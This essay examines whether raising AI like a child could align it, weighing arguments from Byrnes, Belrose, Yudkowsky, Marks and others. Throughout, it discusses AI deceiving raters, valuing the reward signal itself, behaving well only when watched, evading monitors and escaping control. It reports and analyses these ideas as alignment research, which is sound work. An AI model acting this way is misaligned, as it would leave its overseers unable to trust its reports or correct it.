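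The psychologist Alison Gopnik is hopeful for a different reason. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she writes that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children, and that caregivers somehow solve it. In her account, each generation meets a slightly different world and needs some new goals and norms, so caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned while giving children a safe place to experiment. A well-raised child shares its parents' values but can also change or reject them. Gopnik thinks that if truly autonomous AI ever exists, people will have to help it form its own goals too.

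The comparison with raising children is less reassuring because a teenager who rejects her parents' values has ordinary human abilities, while an AI that rejected its makers' values might be far more capable than any person and exist in millions of copies. Pope and Belrose want AI to stay under control, and an upbringing meant to produce independence could work against that.

Scott Viteri, who writes about alignment, argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware or the type of network. Accurate image networks tend to develop the same internal concepts, such as detectors for curves. Reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chat model will write about it than studying the model's weights. Viteri reasons that since values are built out of concepts, similar pressures should shape them too. He expects that octopuses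 who had invented today's AI would have reasonably human values, because no species could build chip factories and worldwide supply chains without learning to cooperate on a huge scale.

Viteri's evidence is better for knowledge than for values, because a con artist and a charity worker can have the same concept of trust. The octopuses would also have had a long history of cooperation before they became powerful, which Viteri doesn't expect of AI. He thinks AI may become smart before it becomes wise.

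In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) base a practical proposal on the comparison with child-rearing. They object that companies first give a model its skills and only then try to add values. They would instead have existing models rewrite the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". *Moby-Dick* would come with a passage in which "I" sit down to read it, and "I" might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. Lessons would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to hard dilemmas in medicine or law. They hope this would tie the model's values so closely to its knowledge that the values would be hard to remove.

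Aydin and colleagues report no experiments. The finding that extra pretraining documents about well-behaved AI reduce misalignment supports their idea of starting early, but doesn't test the first-person rewriting or the order of lessons. They also want the model to take part in social life instead of watching it, but a scripted conversation is still text to predict. A child who hits a playmate sees him cry and may lose a friend, whereas nothing happens to the grandfather in the script if the model predicts the wrong word. The new model would also pick up any flaws the older one put into the text. Aydin and colleagues accept that their method might only be an extra layer of protection.

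### A lever without its machine

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared plans to raise an AI in a loving family to an episode of an old science-fiction series. The heroes capture an alien ship that can turn immaterial and fly through asteroids. Their captain takes its control lever back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky likened a parent's kindness to the lever because it works on machinery in the child's brain. People overlook that machinery because nearly every child has it.

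He draws on evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and respond to it. Somebody who saw only the result might think the cold alone produced the coat. Children's responses to their surroundings are similarly complex, and children don't always copy what they find. For example, children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages develop a full grammar that the adults around them didn't use.

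Yudkowsky therefore argues that building an AI that becomes kind if people raise it kindly would be harder than building one that is kind however it is raised. Designers who can't build the "always kind" AI therefore can't build the one that responds to upbringing either. For example, if an AI wanted only to make paperclips, raising it kindly would not change that goal.

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument for current AI. It cites the Soviet Union's failure to produce perfectly selfless citizens as evidence that upbringing can't produce every kind of character. The failure is some evidence of a limit, but the Soviet campaign wasn't a controlled experiment, and perfect selflessness is far more than most parents hope for.

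Byrnes gives the example of people who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee as one of the family. The animal may get as much love and as many firm rules as any child, but such stories often end in terrible injuries. He summarises his own view in a formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified:

suitable social drives + suitable life experience = pro-social goals and values

Some callous children grow up in ordinary homes, which suggests that experience alone isn't enough. Drives alone aren't enough either, since people from different cultures have different ideas of a good life.

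When Viteri imagined giving an AI a human childhood, Byrnes asked what the AI would be doing all that time. If a robot wandered around a family's house until it found a chessboard, then played against itself for ten years, it would learn only chess, even in a loving home. Another system might learn to predict video of the household. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but this system would say it when people in the video usually say it.

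Viteri answered that a chess program was not the kind of AI he had in mind. He agreed that the programmer has to put something in, but thought it could be as little as setting up how the AI acts and learns from the results. That is a substantial concession, because it makes the dispute about how much designers must supply. One of his suggestions was to let several models exchange messages while they train, so that those that communicate honestly get useful information from the others. Byrnes replied that he had known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who communicated as much as anybody. If a model is honest only because others would stop talking to a liar, it may have no reason to be honest once it no longer needs them.

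### Who deserves the credit for a decent adult?

Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose's discussion of parents mixes two possible explanations for why children turn out well. One is that innate drives make children want to fit in, imitate people they admire and be kind. The other is that parents and society gradually mould them with rewards and punishments. Byrnes leans towards innate drives. He finds the claim that we shape children into kind adults almost as absurd as the claim that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He makes exceptions for extreme cases such as malnutrition, isolation and lead poisoning.

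The comparison with hearts goes too far, since children everywhere grow the same kind of heart but learn different norms. Adoption studies also suggest that warm parenting can reduce an inherited risk of callousness. But even if Byrnes is only partly right, the optimistic argument is much weaker.

Suppose a learner needs the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions to arrive at decent values, and that a child's drives supply 15 and the parents 5. Developers who could convey ten times as much as parents would supply 50, more than enough for an AI with no drives. But if there were 1,000 questions and the child's drives supplied 995 of the answers, the same developers would leave the AI 950 answers short. Parents would succeed in both cases by supplying 5 answers, so we can't infer from their success which case is closer to the truth.

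Pope and Belrose emphasise that human drives are fairly simple. Byrnes agrees, and guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kaj Sotala suggested that simple drives should be easier to find by trial and error in an AI. That seems right, as long as researchers can tell real concern for people from behaviour that only looks like it.

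Byrnes also rejects the idea that companies already give models something like a child's innate drives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains a reward function to predict them. The reward function therefore captures adults' preferences rather than innate drives. For example, a rater who marks a joke as funny conveys only an adult's sense of humour, which has little resemblance to the hormone levels and obscure hypothalamic signals that may be involved in the innate basis of laughter.

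Byrnes doesn't claim this shows that human feedback will fail. He says that if feedback captures adult preferences well, people should argue for it on that basis, without appealing to innate drives. Starting from adult preferences might even be an advantage, since developers could skip the equivalent of childhood. But raters judge only the answers they see, so their feedback may not teach a model to behave well when unobserved, as a decent adult does.

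### What the training examples leave open

In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Sam Marks partly agreed with Pope and Belrose. He accepted that developers have several advantages over parents, and thought AI should have little difficulty imitating human moral judgements. He was very optimistic about language models that aren't much smarter than the smartest people, but had doubts about far more capable systems whose actions people can't easily monitor.

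If people reward a model by pressing a thumbs-up button, and throughout training they press it exactly when they are happy with an answer, the model might come to value either people's happiness or having the button pressed. The examples fit both goals equally well, as with the insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious, so which goal the model learns depends on its prior, even after ten million examples.

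Marks doubts that an AI that knows a lot about the world would find either goal much simpler than the other. The human case doesn't reassure him, because many people become addicted to things, which seems to him like learning to value the reward signal itself.

Raters' mistakes would make matters worse. If a model can get subtle errors past its raters, deceiving them may earn a higher score than honesty. The examples then favour the wrong goal, and a good prior only delays the problem. Marks adds that training can't reward such deception until a model is capable of it, so the problem might appear suddenly as models improve.

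He has another objection for people who think the environment matters most. Children grow up among others about as capable as they are, whose cooperation they need. An AI that dealt mostly with other AI systems might learn to care about those systems instead of people.

Belrose replied to Byrnes that the argument isn't limited to language models and requires only that developers can adjust the AI's circuits directly. Byrnes had objected that a person can lie in bed and work out something new about string theory, so controlling what an AI perceives may not give developers much control. Belrose pointed out that developers can interrupt an AI's reasoning, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state.

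Byrnes had also argued that tests lose their value when an AI keeps learning, because after it reads the morning newspaper it is no longer the AI that developers tested. Belrose would test for this by letting the AI learn in various environments and checking what happens. She argued that if continued learning made the AI unstable, its abilities would suffer too, so she would need a specific reason to think that alignment would fail first and unnoticed. Sotala added that somebody who had studied him for a year wouldn't have to start again every time he read the news.

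Byrnes accepts that the newspaper would probably be harmless, but he worries more about years of learning on the job. Few employers could find a ready-made expert on rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparation, so they would want a capable generalist that could learn whatever the work required. Developers couldn't test it in every job beforehand. Better sample efficiency would make this problem more pressing, because a fast learner would take less time to become different from the version they had tested.

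Belrose is right that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. But that control may not be enough, even with access to the model's weights. Byrnes thinks it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" instead of "banana", although Sotala expected good tools for this much sooner.

Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this works if each generation is well aligned, but perhaps not if people rely on monitoring and other safeguards to keep the AI from doing harm. An AI could behave well under those safeguards until it got a task too hard for people to check.

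### Do language models have the machinery?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 as if programmers would have to code human-like emotional reactions line by line. One reader objected that programs often do things nobody explicitly programmed. Language models are a clear example. Novels, letters and online arguments describe how people treat one another and how they respond, so a model that learns to predict this text also learns what a kind or cruel act usually leads to, without a programmer having to specify the reaction.

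In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why this differs from how people learn. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how he gets it, but you join him only if you also want ice cream or want to do what he does. A language model needs no such motive in pretraining, because learning to predict people's words also teaches it to produce them. A model that started without social drives can therefore acquire the behaviour of people who have them.

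In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a related idea, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite studies in which the same internal patterns represented both the Assistant and characters in ordinary text. Models also sometimes describe themselves as human. One running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

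The theory also makes some comparisons with children useful. Marks and colleagues write that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. This matches the insecure-code experiments, where a legitimate request for the flawed code prevented the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic writes in its *persona selection model* that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

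These results contradict the claim that nothing in an AI could respond as a person would, which is a strong reading of the sceptical argument, but they don't show that the model has the motives it imitates. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement notes that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* warns that ways of thinking copied from people could have different consequences in a mind with different motives.

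For safety, though, a sufficiently thorough imitation would be enough. If a model did what an honest person would do in every situation, it would deceive nobody, whether or not it cared about honesty. Its safety would then depend on whether anything else in the model could interfere. Marks and colleagues compare one possibility to an actor with aims of his own, who might make Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. At the other extreme, the model is a neutral simulator with no goals except those of its characters.

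In a relevant experiment they describe, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help with a mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It showed a similar bias across 50 versions of the test. Before its later training, the same model typically gave both outcomes about equal chances.

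The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote on somebody else's behalf, which wouldn't happen if the model were a neutral simulator. But the model might only have a general habit of avoiding harmful text. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle whether a model has goals apart from those of its characters.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken what models learn from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses partly invented figures to show how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation. The figures give the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The last column converts each increase into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

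| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After human feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checked answers | 30% | 4.9 |

By these figures, pretraining supplies 95% of the gain, a little less than the 99% that Byrnes mentions. But this calculation is a poor guide to a model's character. The last two stages raise the chance of a correct proof 300-fold, and equally strong training in the wrong direction could raise the frequency of a kind of behaviour from 0.1% in the pretrained model to 30%.

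Byrnes argues that human feedback removes rude and incoherent answers but can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that would end as soon as betrayal became advantageous. He fears that training that rewards success on difficult tasks may then favour lying and cheating. Marks and colleagues agree that much more of this training could produce goals that don't come from any human-like character. However, they didn't have the impression that their theory had become worse at predicting models' behaviour after such training grew substantially in 2025. In tests, 2026 models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work but were in some cases better at evading monitors.

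### Other kinds of AI

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI. He expects AGI to work more like a brain, learning by reinforcement, planning with a world model and continuing to learn while in use. He asked Pope and Belrose to state that their essay wouldn't apply to such a system, and Belrose in effect refused. The table shows how much each claim depends on the kind of AI.

| Claim | AI like today's language models | Brain-like reinforcement learning |
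|---|---|---|
| Good examples and role models will influence AI much as they influence people | Plausible, because the model imitates people | Unlikely unless designers build in social drives |
| AI lacks the machinery that responds to kindness | Partly wrong, because text supplies a version of it | Right unless designers supply it |
| Developers can test the AI thoroughly before release | Largely true while its weights stay fixed | Doubtful, because it keeps changing |
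| Developers have more control than parents | True, though perhaps not enough | Belrose says this still holds; Byrnes thinks the advantage is much smaller |
| AI may learn to look good instead of being good | A risk | A risk |

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says he doesn't know whether language models will keep behaving well as they become more powerful. He is much more confident that brain-like systems would have no wish for approval unless programmers wrote one into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

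Byrnes thinks rewarding good behaviour wouldn't be enough. If you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed your robot following a rule, he expects it would learn to want you to notice it following rules, and would break them when you wouldn't notice. He argues that human pride and shame don't depend on being watched, because the brain's reward function responds to people's thoughts as well as their actions.

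Being able to look inside an AI could be valuable here, as Pope and Belrose say. Developers might reward a system partly for what it is thinking. But they would first need a reliable way to recognise good intentions in its internal activity, and the system might learn to think in ways that their detector missed.

Current AI doesn't fit neatly into one column, because companies train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In 2023 Byrnes said he often worried that somebody would decide language models are fairly safe, make them more powerful with open-ended reinforcement learning, and never check whether the original reasons for thinking them safe still applied.

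### Must a machine need what a child needs?

Sceptics can also rely too much on the comparison with children. Some people grow up callous despite a normal upbringing, which is good evidence that human brains need certain drives to develop concern for others. But a mind without those drives wouldn't necessarily behave like a psychopath. A callous person still gets hungry and angry and may want status or revenge, while an AI needn't have any of these motives.

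Byrnes can reply that almost any strong goal would be dangerous. If a capable enough AI pursues a goal in the world more strongly than it pursues obedience, it has a reason to escape control. This argument is serious, but it is about goals and planning, and facts about childhood give it little support. It also applies only to AI that pursues some goal that strongly, and Byrnes expects people to build such AI on purpose.

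A machine can also make up for a missing prior with more examples. A child may need an innate interest in other people to learn fairness from a few hundred quarrels over toys. Developers can give a model millions of such cases, so it may learn fairness without that interest. More examples won't help if they all fit both the right goal and a wrong one, as with the thumbs-up button. Developers then need examples that fit only one of the goals, such as answers that pleased the raters but later turned out to contain a mistake.

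Neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes thinks a machine has to repeat a human childhood. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be stupid and dangerous to build an AI that tests its limits and needs punishment, when it could ask what those limits are. Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably suit an AI that had the right drives, but he doubts the AI would need one. He would also rather leave out some traits children have, such as rage and pleasure in other people's misfortune. He believes designers could weaken these while strengthening compassion, though there might be side effects.

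Even a perfect copy of a child's social drives might not produce a decent AI. Seth Herd, another commenter on Byrnes's post, pointed out that those drives evolved to work in ordinary human surroundings. An AI might have no body, think at a different speed and spend its time among copies of itself. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how drives and experience combine to form values, because they can't assume that the combination that works in people would work in a machine.
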